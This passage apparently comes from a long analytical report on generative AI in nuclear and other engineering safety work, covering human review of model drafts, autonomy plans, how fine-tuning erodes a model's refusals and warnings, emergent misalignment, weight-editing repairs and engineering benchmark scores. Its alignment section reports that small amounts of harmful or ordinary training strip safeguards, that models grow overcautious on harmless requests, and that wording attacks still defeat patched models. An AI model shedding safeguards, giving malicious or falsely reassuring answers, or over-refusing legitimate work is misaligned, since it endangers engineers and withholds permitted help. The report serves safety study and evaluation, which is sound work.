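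Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that review can make up for this. A language model can produce convincing text that contains a subtle error or omits a requirement, and even an expert may trust it too much. They expect that reviewing such text carefully enough would take longer than writing it. They cite Graydon and Lehman at NASA, who found no substantiated evidence that language models can write the arguments in safety cases appropriately. Graydon and Lehman conclude that automation changes a person's role, and that the new role "might set the human up to fail".

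One of Guerra and Khlaaf's examples comes from a Microsoft proposal for using AI in licensing. A user asks an OpenAI model to describe a diagram from a plant's renewal application, then asks for a table like an existing one, but for a project in Pennsylvania. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that anyone qualified to work on a nuclear licence should already understand both. The example suggests that the proposal treats licensing largely as a matter of formatting and language, though it doesn't prove that experts will use the tools this way.

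Some of Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence is weak or out of date. They report that GPT-4o and a Claude model scored below 50% on a set of short factual questions, but that study is from 2024. It also tested what models could recall, whereas tools such as Gordian work from retrieved documents. Guerra and Khlaaf compare these scores with the 95% to 99% reliability expected of nuclear safety systems, but that reliability is the chance that equipment does its job when needed, which is a different quantity from the share of questions answered correctly.

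Their main argument still holds after these corrections because it does not depend on the model's accuracy. If engineers come to understand a plant by drafting, having a model draft for them could reduce that understanding even if the model made no mistakes.

### Replies to exclusion, and answers to them

Supporters of approval can say that the argument about understanding would also rule out the safety analyses that operators have long bought from contractors. Few operators write every page of a licence application themselves. British nuclear regulators allow this if the operator remains an "intelligent customer", meaning that it has staff who understand the work well enough to specify it, question it and use it. An operator could treat a model's draft in the same way. However, a contractor's engineers have thought through their analysis and can answer questions about it, whereas the operator's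 reviewer may be the first person to think through a model's draft. The intelligent-customer standard would therefore have to be stricter for models than for contractors.

Another reply is that excluding the model also carries risks. Lauderdale told Axios that he sees no way for the nuclear industry to expand as planned without generative AI, because the industry is short of engineers. He sells the product, but the shortage is real, and a tired engineer without an assistant may never find the relevant report. As an invented example, suppose a plant investigates 200 equipment problems a year, and for 20 of them a report from another plant would reveal a dangerous cause. If keyword searches find half of those reports and an assistant finds 80%, excluding the assistant means missing six more of them every year. If the assistant also misleads the engineers in 1% of investigations, it does so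 twice a year. Nobody can tell whether excluding the assistant is safer without real figures, and the published accounts of NIVA don't supply them.

Plants already accept that engineers make mistakes, but an individual engineer's mistakes mostly stay at one plant. If most of the US fleet comes to use the same search tool, and it tends to overlook some kind of report, engineers at many plants could miss the same warning in the same year. Plants can reduce this risk by keeping an ordinary keyword search and using it for safety questions, even when the assistant's answer looks complete.

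Whether approval saves time depends on what the engineer checks. Suppose three people would have spent five weeks writing Gordian's 208 pages, or 600 hours in all, and each page makes ten factual claims. Checking all 2,080 claims is faster than writing the chapter only if each check averages under about 17 minutes. Confirming that a cited passage exists and contains the number might take two minutes, for a total of about 70 hours. Finding out whether the number is right for a worn valve could take days. Guerra and Khlaaf's prediction that review would take longer is therefore unconvincing for simple source checks, but much more convincing for the thinking that a licence is supposed to record. Their evidence is a study in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19% slower.

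Models have improved greatly since then. Better drafts should contain fewer errors, but they may also make reviewers less watchful. If a draft has ten errors and the reviewer finds 90% of them, one remains. If a better model makes only one error and a less attentive reviewer has a 50% chance of finding it, half an error remains on average. The better model is safer in this example despite the weaker review, and would lose its advantage only if the reviewer missed every error. This is a serious argument against permanently excluding models because of old accuracy figures. However, it doesn't show whether the remaining errors are the kind that matter most, such as a safety limit misreported as an operating range.

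One compromise, which Chen and colleagues used for tool wear, is to have the language model explain a diagnosis but not make it. Argonne National Laboratory has combined a language model with PRO-AID, a diagnostic tool that finds faults by comparing a plant's data with physics-based models. Another program turns PRO-AID's reasoning into a fixed structure, and the language model describes the fault to operators within that structure. In a press release quoted in Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, the laboratory presents this as a way to eliminate hallucinations. That claim may be too strong, since an explanation can be accurate in every detail and still emphasise the wrong one. The approach also works only for faults that the physics-based models cover.

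### Plans for more autonomy

Other groups want AI to do more than advise. In July 2026, the Institute of Modern Physics described a plan in *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* to build AI into every stage of a Chinese reactor system called ADANES, from design to maintenance. The institute is part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is developing the reactor. The plan has five layers: a shared data infrastructure, physics-based models of the plant, control of physical systems, coordination between AI agents, and continuous evolution.

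The ADANES reactor cannot sustain a chain reaction without particles from an accelerator, so switching off the beam stops the reaction, although the fuel continues to give off heat. This makes autonomy easier to justify than in a conventional reactor. The institute acknowledges that joining an accelerator to a reactor makes the system harder to run steadily over long periods. A person may be unable to follow the interactions quickly enough to approve an action in time. For fast control, the realistic alternatives to human approval are therefore independent protection and excluding the model.

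He Yuan, the project's technical director, says the plan combines data with physics-based models and expert knowledge to reconcile opaque AI with the industry's strict safety requirements. That is a reasonable direction, but the announcement reports no tests and does not specify which actions would need a person's approval. Construction was still under way on the facility intended to verify the reactor's engineering.

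Researchers elsewhere in China's nuclear programme are more cautious. *人工智能赋能核科技发展*, a 2025 review of AI at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, finds that existing large models are hard to explain and that their accuracy, robustness and safety in key nuclear settings still need extensive, strict verification.

Automatic control does not require a language model. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, describes how engineers at Purdue University adjusted a research reactor's power remotely and automatically, which they say was a first for the United States. Her account doesn't attribute the control to a language model. Someone could favour much more automation in reactors and still want language models kept away from the controls.

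### When a draft shapes the decision

Requiring an engineer's approval and the cyber agencies' warning both depend on a distinction between advising and deciding. The distinction is clear enough for a simple search. If an engineer asks for the torque of a particular bolt and opens the manual page that the assistant cites, the assistant has saved the engineer some time without making a decision.

NIVA's next assistant will make it harder to keep the model out of safety decisions. Atomic Canyon planned to start a restricted trial of the troubleshooting tool late in 2026. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the tool would take plant staff through a problem step by step and suggest which parts might have failed. Each suggestion would cite the original records so that engineers could check them before touching any equipment.

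Suppose a pump starts to vibrate, and the cause could be imbalance, misalignment, a worn bearing or a cracked shaft. The tool lists only the first three, with citations. An engineer opens every cited record, finds them all accurate and chooses the bearing. The engineer makes the decision and signs for it, but never considers the cracked shaft because the tool left it out. As with the maintenance plan that omitted the relief valve, checking what is on the page does not reveal what is missing, and the plant's records will show only that a qualified person approved the repair.

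The same thing happens with rankings. If a shutdown has room for only ten of 40 jobs and a model ranks the relief-valve test thirtieth, an engineer who studies just the top fifteen in effect postpones the test without considering it.

An adviser whose advice never changed a decision would be useless, so influence alone is no objection. What matters is how engineers decide when the advice is wrong. Let c be the chance that an engineer working alone reaches the right decision. Let a be the chance with a correct draft, b the chance with a wrong one, and m the share of drafts that are correct. The draft improves decisions on average when

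ma + (1 − m)b > c, which means m > (c − b)/(a − b).

Suppose an engineer is right 90% of the time alone, 99% of the time with a correct draft from the model and 50% of the time with a wrong one. The model then helps if more than about 82% of its drafts are correct, since (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.99 − 0.50) = 0.816. If 95% were correct, the engineer's success rate would rise from 90% to 96.6%.

That is a good argument for using the model, but the same numbers undermine the claim that it only advises. When the draft is wrong, the engineer's success rate falls from 90% to 50%, so in a net 40 of every 100 such cases the draft turns a right decision into a wrong one. The model would only be advising if b were close to c, so that a wrong draft barely lowered the engineer's success rate. Only experiments on reviewers can establish how close they are. The average also has the same flaw as the accuracy scores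 discussed earlier, because it gives a cracked shaft the same weight as a minor repair.

The EU AI Act already contains a better test than whether an engineer signs off on the model's output. A system with a listed high-risk use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a preparatory task, unless it poses a significant risk of harm, including by materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A tool that finds a page in a manual would probably be exempt, but one that chooses which three possible causes of a fault an engineer sees probably would not, even though the engineer has the final say. Plants outside Europe could apply the same test to their own uses of AI. Much of what companies now call drafting or decision support would then need the same safeguards as a safety decision.

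Writing down the possible causes of the vibration before seeing the tool's list would help to protect the engineer's judgement. The engineer could then use the tool to look for anything missing. This would keep the benefit that the Department of Energy reports, which is help in finding gaps, and would leave the initial reasoning with a person, as Guerra and Khlaaf want. However, an engineer may assume that nothing is missing if the tool finds no gaps, and much of the time saved by using the tool would be lost.

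A plant might therefore ask engineers to work out only the safety-critical claims themselves before reading the draft, and to check the other claims against their sources. In the invented count for Gordian's chapter, perhaps a hundred of the 2,080 claims would concern safety limits and the assumptions behind them. The engineers would also have to select these claims themselves, because otherwise the model's selection would determine which claims they examined most closely.

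## Does specialisation weaken a model's alignment?

Engineers have fewer problems to catch if the model already behaves well. Companies that release general models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests and flag uncertain answers. Engineers who adapt such a model for a plant want it to keep this behaviour, but further training may change it unintentionally.

The question became prominent when Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave the fine-tuned models 330 harmful instructions, drawn from 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer for harm. Training on a few deliberately harmful examples removed most of the models' safeguards. More surprisingly, training on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions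 with helpful answers, also made both models more willing to help with harmful requests, though to a lesser degree.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an idea of the scale in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained newer models on Alpaca, either adjusting every weight or using LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the weights. They then tested the models on harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' benchmark and measured general knowledge with a four-option test, on which guessing scores 25%.

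| Model and method | Harmful requests fulfilled: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | General knowledge: before, after 100, after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6%, 55.0%, 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6%, 68.2%, 65.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3%, 69.7%, 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3%, 74.2%, 71.7% |

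The LoRA result for Llama is more worrying than the more dramatic result of training all its weights. Full training on 5,000 examples left the model's general knowledge close to guessing, and no developer would release a model in that state. With LoRA, the model kept nearly all its knowledge, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem, yet it fulfilled almost half of the harmful requests. Specialised models often learn from far more than 5,000 examples. But the same training barely affected Qwen, so the loss of alignment is not inevitable.

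### How far the scores move by chance

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much figures such as 44.8% depend on chance. They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights and a Mistral model with seven billion on equal-sized portions of Alpaca and Dolly. Each run made five passes through the data, and they saved the model after each pass. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. In total, they tested 150 versions on 440 unsafe requests each.

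In every case, fine-tuning on these two collections substantially raised the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. That basic finding is solid, but the size of the increase is much less certain. In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four passes through Dolly, the share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same finished model repeatedly, because chat models normally generate text partly at random. One version responded to a racist request with a reprimand on one attempt and fulfilled it on another.

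A range of nine points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four points, or about √2 × 4 = 5.7 points for the difference between two single runs. Two models tested once each would therefore have to differ by roughly 11 points to give good evidence that one was safer. The nine-point range is the worst case in the study, and scores near zero may vary less. Even so, one run per model is enough to detect a collapse in safety from 6% to 75%, but not to show that a model scoring 5% is safer than one scoring 8%.

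Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, after which the model fulfilled a smaller share of unsafe requests. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after training. A plant that trains an open model on its own computers to keep its drawings confidential would not get those safeguards.

### A test in telecoms

The most direct evidence from an engineering field concerns telephone networks. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on telecoms questions and had experts write 125 harmful requests about networks, on topics such as authentication, signalling and privacy. After training on 600,000 questions, Llama 2 answered 38.7% of telecoms questions correctly, up from 29.0%, but it also fulfilled 28.0% of the harmful requests, up from 2.3%. That rise is too large to be explained by the choice of random seed.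 The researchers report comparable harm from training on only 80 questions.

They also tested two public telecoms models whose developers had used continued pretraining. These fulfilled 43.8% and 50% of the harmful telecoms requests, and both explained how to destroy a mobile phone mast. But continued pretraining usually starts from a raw model with no safety training, and the instruction data that the developers added afterwards contained no explicit safety examples. Specialisation can't weaken the alignment of a model built this way, because the model was never aligned. A company that takes this route must do the alignment work itself.

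### What the extra training disturbs

Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. A simple picture shows how a small change in the weights could do this. Suppose the model gives refusing a score R and complying a score C, and refuses with probability

σ(R − C), where σ is the same function as in the preference formula earlier.

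Suppose R is 12 and C is 10 for a harmful request, so the model refuses 88% of the time. Every example in the new training data shows a helpful answer, so training raises C by 3 for all requests. The chance of refusal falls to σ(−1), or 27%. For a harmless request with R at 2 and C at 10, the chance of refusal falls from 0.03% to 0.002%. Someone who tested the model only with ordinary questions would see no difference.

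The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Guo and colleagues found when they examined the internal state of a fine-tuned Llama model layer by layer. The refusal signal still grew towards the output, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher. Training on ten safety examples undid the damage from fine-tuning on 100 ordinary ones, and 50 undid the damage from 5,000. Such a quick recovery would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had erased what the model had learned about harm.

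Another of their tests is less persuasive than it seems. Copying the final layer's state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal. But a model computes its next word directly from that state, so the copy would restore most of the behaviour no matter where the damage started.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, describe the loss of alignment as a gradual movement. They treated a model's weights as a position in space and marked the directions from there towards a copy trained on harmful answers and a copy trained to be safer. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary examples from Dolly. The weights drifted steadily in the harmful direction and hardly moved in the safe one. A safety score fell only from 5 to 4 over most of the drift, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed.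 A developer who finds a model safe partway through training could therefore still end up with an unsafe one.

Some training examples cause more drift than others. Wang and colleagues ranked examples by the direction each would push the weights, then trained separate models on 1,000 examples from each fifth of the ranking. The model trained on examples from the riskiest fifth fulfilled 71.3% of harmful requests, while the model trained on examples from the safest fifth fulfilled 2.6%, although both sets came from the same innocuous collection. A developer could use such scores to filter training data.

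Guo and colleagues had less success with selection. They used two older scoring methods to pick the 100 least risky examples, and the resulting models still fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests. The choice of score may explain part of the disagreement, but the training settings probably explain more. Guo and colleagues trained every weight at ten times the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that Wang and colleagues used for the same kind of training. At the lower rate, models trained on even the riskiest group of examples fulfilled only 10.7% of harmful requests, so the training settings may matter as much as the content of the data.

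In engineering, filtering out the riskiest training examples might also remove useful material such as torque tables. Earlier research that Djuhera and colleagues cite found that lists, tables and mathematical formats damage a model's alignment more than other text does, and maintenance manuals are full of them.

An older explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) takes this view and adapts methods for preventing forgetting to protect a model's safety training. Fraser and colleagues found some support for it. The Llama model was much less harmful after training on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions than after training on the answers supplied in those collections. Most of the damage therefore came from the new content rather than the training process itself. This is a problem for specialisation, whose purpose is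 to add new content. The two explanations are compatible. Light training may mainly disturb the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, while heavy training also erases knowledge, as the general-knowledge scores above suggest.

### Bad examples that spread

Most of the losses described so far came from training on harmless data. In 2025, Betley et al. reported that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also gave malicious answers to innocent questions unrelated to code. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, goes beyond a loss of refusals. OpenAI researchers later produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in other fields, including car maintenance.

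The bad behaviour spreads widely but unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal state on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules for one narrow task, but none taught the task equally well while keeping the model clearly better behaved elsewhere. A company therefore cannot count on a change of schedule to prevent the problem. It also needs to test the model on subjects outside its field, since a model could pass every question about pumps and still give terrible advice on reporting an accident.

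Maintenance records contain many wrong answers, most of them honest mistakes, as when a technician blames a bearing and a later inspection finds a bent shaft. Such mistakes can teach the model a wrong diagnosis, but they probably pose little risk of emergent misalignment. Betley et al. trained on only insecure code, whereas a plant's honest mistakes are mixed with many more correct entries.

Knowingly false records are more worrying. Suppose someone closes a work order with "no fault found" although the attached vibration readings are well over the limit. A model trained to reproduce that entry learns to give a reassuring conclusion that contradicts the evidence. If many entries are like this, the model might well do the same with other kinds of evidence. Nobody can tell from the experiments on general models how many such entries it would take.

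In one of Betley et al.'s control experiments, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. Learning to write the same insecure code then did not make the model misbehave elsewhere. The implied intention behind the answer apparently mattered as well as the flaw in it. This suggests that a plant could keep bad records in its training data if it labelled them as bad. A false "no fault found" entry is harmful when presented as a correct answer, but it becomes a useful lesson when followed by the later failure report. The same applies to a superseded beam calculation in a design file.

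### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to mix refusals into the training data. Djuhera and colleagues added 2,500 refusals to the 600,000 telecoms questions. Llama 2 then fulfilled 5.5% of the harmful telecoms requests instead of 28.0%, and its accuracy on telecoms stayed at 38.7%. Two methods that alter only the layers where the LoRA correction deviates from the original safety training reduced the rate to 6.5% and 3.5%. The test had 125 requests, so a three-point difference is about four answers, which is too few to show which method is best.

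A company that has downloaded a finished model may be unable to retrain it. SPECTRA, which Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, edits the weights directly. It first finds the "refusal direction" in the original model, which is the difference between its average internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. It then changes a table of weights W in the specialised model to

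W′ = W + α r rᵀ W̃.

Here r is the refusal direction, α sets the strength, and W̃ is the part of W that is most active on harmful prompts. A harmless question should hardly activate that part, so its answer should hardly change. The researchers tested this on specialised versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma 2, using harmful requests from each model's field and 1,000 harmless instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled: before | After | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
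|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | +1.3 points |

These are good results for a method that needs no training, but the Gemma finance model lost five points on a reading test, and each model needed its own settings. An attack that searches for wording to defeat the safeguards still succeeded in 43% of cases against the Llama law model and 47% against the Llama finance model.

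Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, offer a similar patch that a company can attach or remove. They extract it once from the original model and reuse it on every model descended from it. For small models, extraction takes one or two minutes on one graphics processor. They also audited public models before patching them. On a 100-point scale, eight descendants of a small Llama model had lost an average of 4.9 points for safety. Four descendants of a small Qwen model had lost none on average but were 20.1 points worse at accepting harmless requests. Specialisation can therefore make a model too cautious as well as too compliant. The sample included models that their makers had deliberately made unsafe, so these averages do not describe a typical specialised model.

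The patch raised the Llama group's safety by 8.5 points and lowered its acceptance of harmless requests by 2.1, though three of the Llama descendants were worse overall. On larger Qwen models, with 27 billion weights, it raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5. The exact point changes deserve little weight, because the three language models that judged the answers agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of them, and relying on a single judge could turn a safety gain into a loss.

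A third kind of repair leaves the specialised model's weights unchanged and uses another model to steer it. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a system that lets the specialised model begin its answer, then checks whether the answer is heading towards harm. If it is, the system pushes the model's internal state in a safer direction, taken from a general model, for about 50 word fragments and then lets it finish unaided. Answers take 1.3 times as long, and the method requires running a second model. Steering reduced a programming model's share of insecure code from 18% to 14% and raised a mathematics model's rate of safe responses from 92% to 96%, with almost no change in performance on ordinary tasks. The medical model in the study already refused 99% of unsafe requests, so there was little to repair.

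Wang and colleagues' account of drift suggests a simpler approach, which is to apply a LoRA correction at less than full strength. Halving the strength halves how far the weights move in every direction, including the harmful one. If safety collapses only after the weights have moved a certain distance, a weaker correction might keep most of the refusals. The developer might not lose much skill either, since the oil-drilling models described earlier gave their best answers at less than full strength. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test.

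### Refusing a saboteur and warning an engineer

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether a model refuses to help someone do harm. Plants do have to consider sabotage, but most people who consult a maintenance model mean well. Suppose a technician wants to hang a two-tonne load from a beam and asks how far apart to put the bolts. The drawing supplied with the question limits the beam to 1.5 tonnes. Because the request isn't malicious, a model with a perfect refusal score could still give the bolt spacing without mentioning that the load is too heavy for the beam.

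Specialisation might improve warnings of this kind, because a model that has learned more about beams should be better at noticing an overload. That knowledge does not make it more willing to refuse a saboteur. One could reasonably conclude that the research on refusals has little bearing on engineering.

But to warn a user, the model needs the habit of volunteering warnings as well as the relevant knowledge, and fine-tuning may disturb that habit as easily as it disturbs refusal. Engineering training sets tend to pair a question with a short, correct answer. If 10,000 questions about bolts all have a bare number as the answer, the model learns to give the number and stop. It also learns to admit doubt less often if none of the answers is "I can't tell without the drawing", because fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in the data. A general model that used to decline a fifth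 of hard questions might end up declining almost none, and tests that use malicious requests would not reveal the change.

The repairs would probably not restore such warnings. SPECTRA and the patch by Han and Takahashi both strengthen a model's reaction to prompts that look harmful, and the question about the beam looks routine. They could also make a model refuse questions about legitimate maintenance that looks dangerous. For example, a technician has to disable a gas detector to calibrate it, and may improvise if the model refuses to explain how.

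Gan and colleagues' programming test is closer to what engineers need, because insecure code is a hidden flaw in ordinary work. However, general models also write insecure code, so a rate of 18% does not show that specialisation caused the problem. Outside software, the telecoms models are the clearest engineering case, but they too were tested on harmful requests. The evaluations of car-repair, bearing and power-grid models described earlier mostly measured whether answers were correct or plans workable. They did not compare how readily a model gave warnings before and after specialisation.

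An experiment could settle the question at moderate cost. Researchers would take one general model and specialise it for a single field in four ways: retrieval alone, LoRA, training every weight, and LoRA with warnings and admissions of doubt mixed into the data. Retrieval is a good baseline because it leaves the weights unchanged. Each kind of training would need at least five seeds, given what Fraser and colleagues found. Researchers would also train models on the general model's own answers to the same questions, to separate the effect of new content from that of training itself.

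The test cases would include hazards that the user doesn't ask about, questions that omit a necessary measurement, requests from a manager who wants to keep production going, and legitimate jobs that sound dangerous. They would also include malicious requests, to show whether refusals and warnings rise and fall together. For each hidden hazard, the researchers would also ask the model about it directly, for example whether a beam is overloaded. If the model identifies the hazard when asked but doesn't mention it otherwise, it has an alignment problem rather than a knowledge problem. Practising engineers would grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. About 200 hazard cases per version would normally be enough to detect a fall in the warning rate from 90% to 80%.

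If warnings survived LoRA but not heavier training, developers could keep a general model's alignment by using LoRA. If warnings fell while refusals held steady, a plant could learn almost nothing from a good refusal score about the risk that matters most to it. The result might also differ for larger models. Most of the experiments above used models with fewer than ten billion weights, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models are as fragile. Small models are still the right place to start, because they are the ones a company can afford to train on its own computers.

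## How often do models give wrong or dangerous engineering answers?

The share of dangerous answers that safeguards must catch depends on how often the model gives them. Suppose a company asks a maintenance model 50,000 questions a year and will accept one undetected dangerous answer a year. If 1% of the answers are dangerous, the safeguards must catch 499 of the 500 dangerous answers each year. If only one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, they must catch four out of five.

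In most recent engineering tests, models get far more than 1% of the questions wrong, but many of those wrong answers would hurt nobody. The strongest models tested, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, have successors that may do better.

### What a wrong answer does to the work

| Kind of error | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Invented standard or source | A report cites a clause of a pressure code that does not exist | A made-up requirement replaces a real one |
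| Wrong calculation or unit | A pressure limit of 150 psi becomes 150 bar | A vessel runs at up to 14.5 times its limit |
| Missed hazard | A plan for welding inside a tank omits that argon can displace the air | The welder suffocates |
| Unsafe maintenance step | A procedure loosens the bolts on a steam pipe before venting it | Steam burns the technician |
| False confidence | The model says which way power flows along a line from voltages that don't settle the question | Operators plan around a flow that may run the other way |
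| Agreement with a mistaken premise | An engineer wrongly believes a substation is cut off, and the model calculates the emergency supply it needs | Operators act on a false picture of the grid |

People notice some of these errors much sooner than others. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the April congress of the vehicle engineers' association SAE, classify the uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by how independently the model acts, how much its output affects, and how observable that output is. They conclude that the models offer substantial benefits but add significant risk to development if engineers use them without safeguards, and they warn against rejecting the tools without good reason.

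Errors in structural engineering are more dangerous when people can't see them. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.2 wrote scripts for three programs that analyse building frames. It failed every problem with the two commercial programs, SAP2000 and ETABS. Some of the SAP2000 files departed slightly from the required format and would not load, which wastes an engineer's time but endangers nobody. Another script left out nodes, the points where beams and columns meet. If a program accepts a script like that, it will calculate stresses for a frame that doesn't match the intended building.

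### Scores on engineering questions

Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) tested several of these errors directly in *PS-HalluBench*. They wrote 200 questions about power grids and put them to ten models, which could not run software or look anything up.

| Task | Average of ten models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a quantity or best design | 31% | 60% |
| Identifying connections in a grid | 30% | 70% |
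| Finding breaches of operating limits | 22% | 62.5% |
| Judging whether a premise is true | 55% | 87.5% |
| Judging whether there is enough information | 59% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest of the ten models, at 73.5% overall. It spotted false premises well but missed or misreported breached limits in more than a third of cases. Each of its scores is based on 40 questions, so the true figure could be up to about 15 points higher or lower. The models also leaned towards answering. Across all ten, 78% of responses were correct when the question contained enough information, but only 41% when it did not.

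*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on maintenance advice. Its 6,690 multiple-choice questions came from 118 rules that engineers had written for 16 types of equipment, such as pumps, boilers and chillers. Each rule links a set of sensor conditions to the things a technician should check. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, averaging 73.6% across equipment types, and GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were within a point of it. When the questions had ten options instead of four, the leader's score fell to 59.8%.

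Nine practitioners averaged 45%. Models may know more about these rules than most technicians, but the low human score also suggests that many answers marked wrong are checks that the rule does not list. Most of the questions (58%) concern air-handling units in buildings, where a wrong check usually wastes time and energy.

The results of a variation on the test are more worrying. De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that "above 80°F" became "below 80°F", and added the option "none of the above". Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original answer 63% of the time, and none of the eight models chose "none of the above" more than 24% of the time. Some of these answers may be defensible, since a stuck valve can make a room too hot or too cold, although the researchers checked the questions by hand. If most of them are real errors, the models are recognising a familiar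 rule without reading its conditions properly, and a technician with an unusual fault would get advice meant for a more common one.

Models can also miss a hazard because no single reading looks wrong. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o, on 60 scenarios with readings from physical sensors. The models were nearly perfect at noticing one reading above its limit. But they consistently gave no precautionary warning when several readings rose together and stayed below their limits. An experienced operator might well worry about a pump whose temperature, vibration and pressure had all climbed to 90% of their limits in the same week.

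Evidence is mixed on how much poor arithmetic contributes to wrong answers. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) attributes at most 9% of failures in engineering design to pure calculation errors, and lists missing knowledge, broken constraints and invented equations among the other causes. But *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a set of about 1,240 questions on nuclear engineering, found models considerably weaker on calculations and concepts than on facts. In DiagnosticIQ, each additional arithmetic or comparison operation in a question cut Claude Opus 4.6's odds of a correct answer by 47%, which would lower a 75% chance of being right to about 61%. Calculation is the easiest weakness to fix, because a model can use ordinary software for the arithmetic.

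### Weighting errors by their consequences

All these scores count a trivial error and a fatal one equally. Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, define a measure for power grids that gives serious failures more weight:

severity missed = (total severity of the dangerous cases missed) / (total severity of all dangerous cases).

Suppose one possible failure has a severity of 10 and nine others each have a severity of 1. A model that misses only the worst one misses 10% of the failures but 10/19, or 53%, of the total severity.

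The published results use other measures. The models had to find the 20 worst of 1,035 possible pairs of line failures on a small test grid, and could simulate only 80 pairs. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the worst pairs on average. A simple rule that starts with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%, and random choice found 8%. GPT-5.5 could have matched the rule's score by following it, since the rule was among its tools. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit a report, so only 2% of them appeared in what an engineer would have read.

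Chowdhury and colleagues show how poorly accuracy can predict the consequences of a model's answers. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 had to choose where to connect small generators to a local grid to limit power losses and keep voltages steady. The "shortfall" below is how much worse the chosen layout was than the best possible one.

| Method | Best layout found | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
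| GPT-5.4 alone | 20% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.4, one round of simulation | 42.5% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4, two rounds | 55% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4, five rounds | 70% | 2.9% |
| Simple rule with simulation | 55% | 21.8% |

One round of simulation more than doubled the number of correct answers, but the average shortfall grew slightly. The simple rule was right as often as GPT-5.4 with two rounds, but its average shortfall was almost six times as large.

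Measuring power losses and voltage deviations still falls well short of measuring injuries. When De Silva and colleagues also weighted their results by the money each correct recommendation would save, Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) introduces a test on the rules for shipping dangerous goods by sea. Experts set the weight of each part, and human practitioners provide a baseline. Other fields could use the same design.

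### Hazard analyses by models and by experts

Car makers rate hazards under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. For each hazardous event, engineers judge how severe the injuries could be, how often the driving situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. They then use a lookup table to convert these three ratings into either a safety level from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements, or "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

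Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, gathered 3,000 of these analyses from certified engineers' work on real car projects and compared nine models with the engineers on 1,000 of them. Every case involved the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force when it should not. The models nearly always identified correctly who was at risk. They were poor at linking the event to its causes and setting, where the best score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

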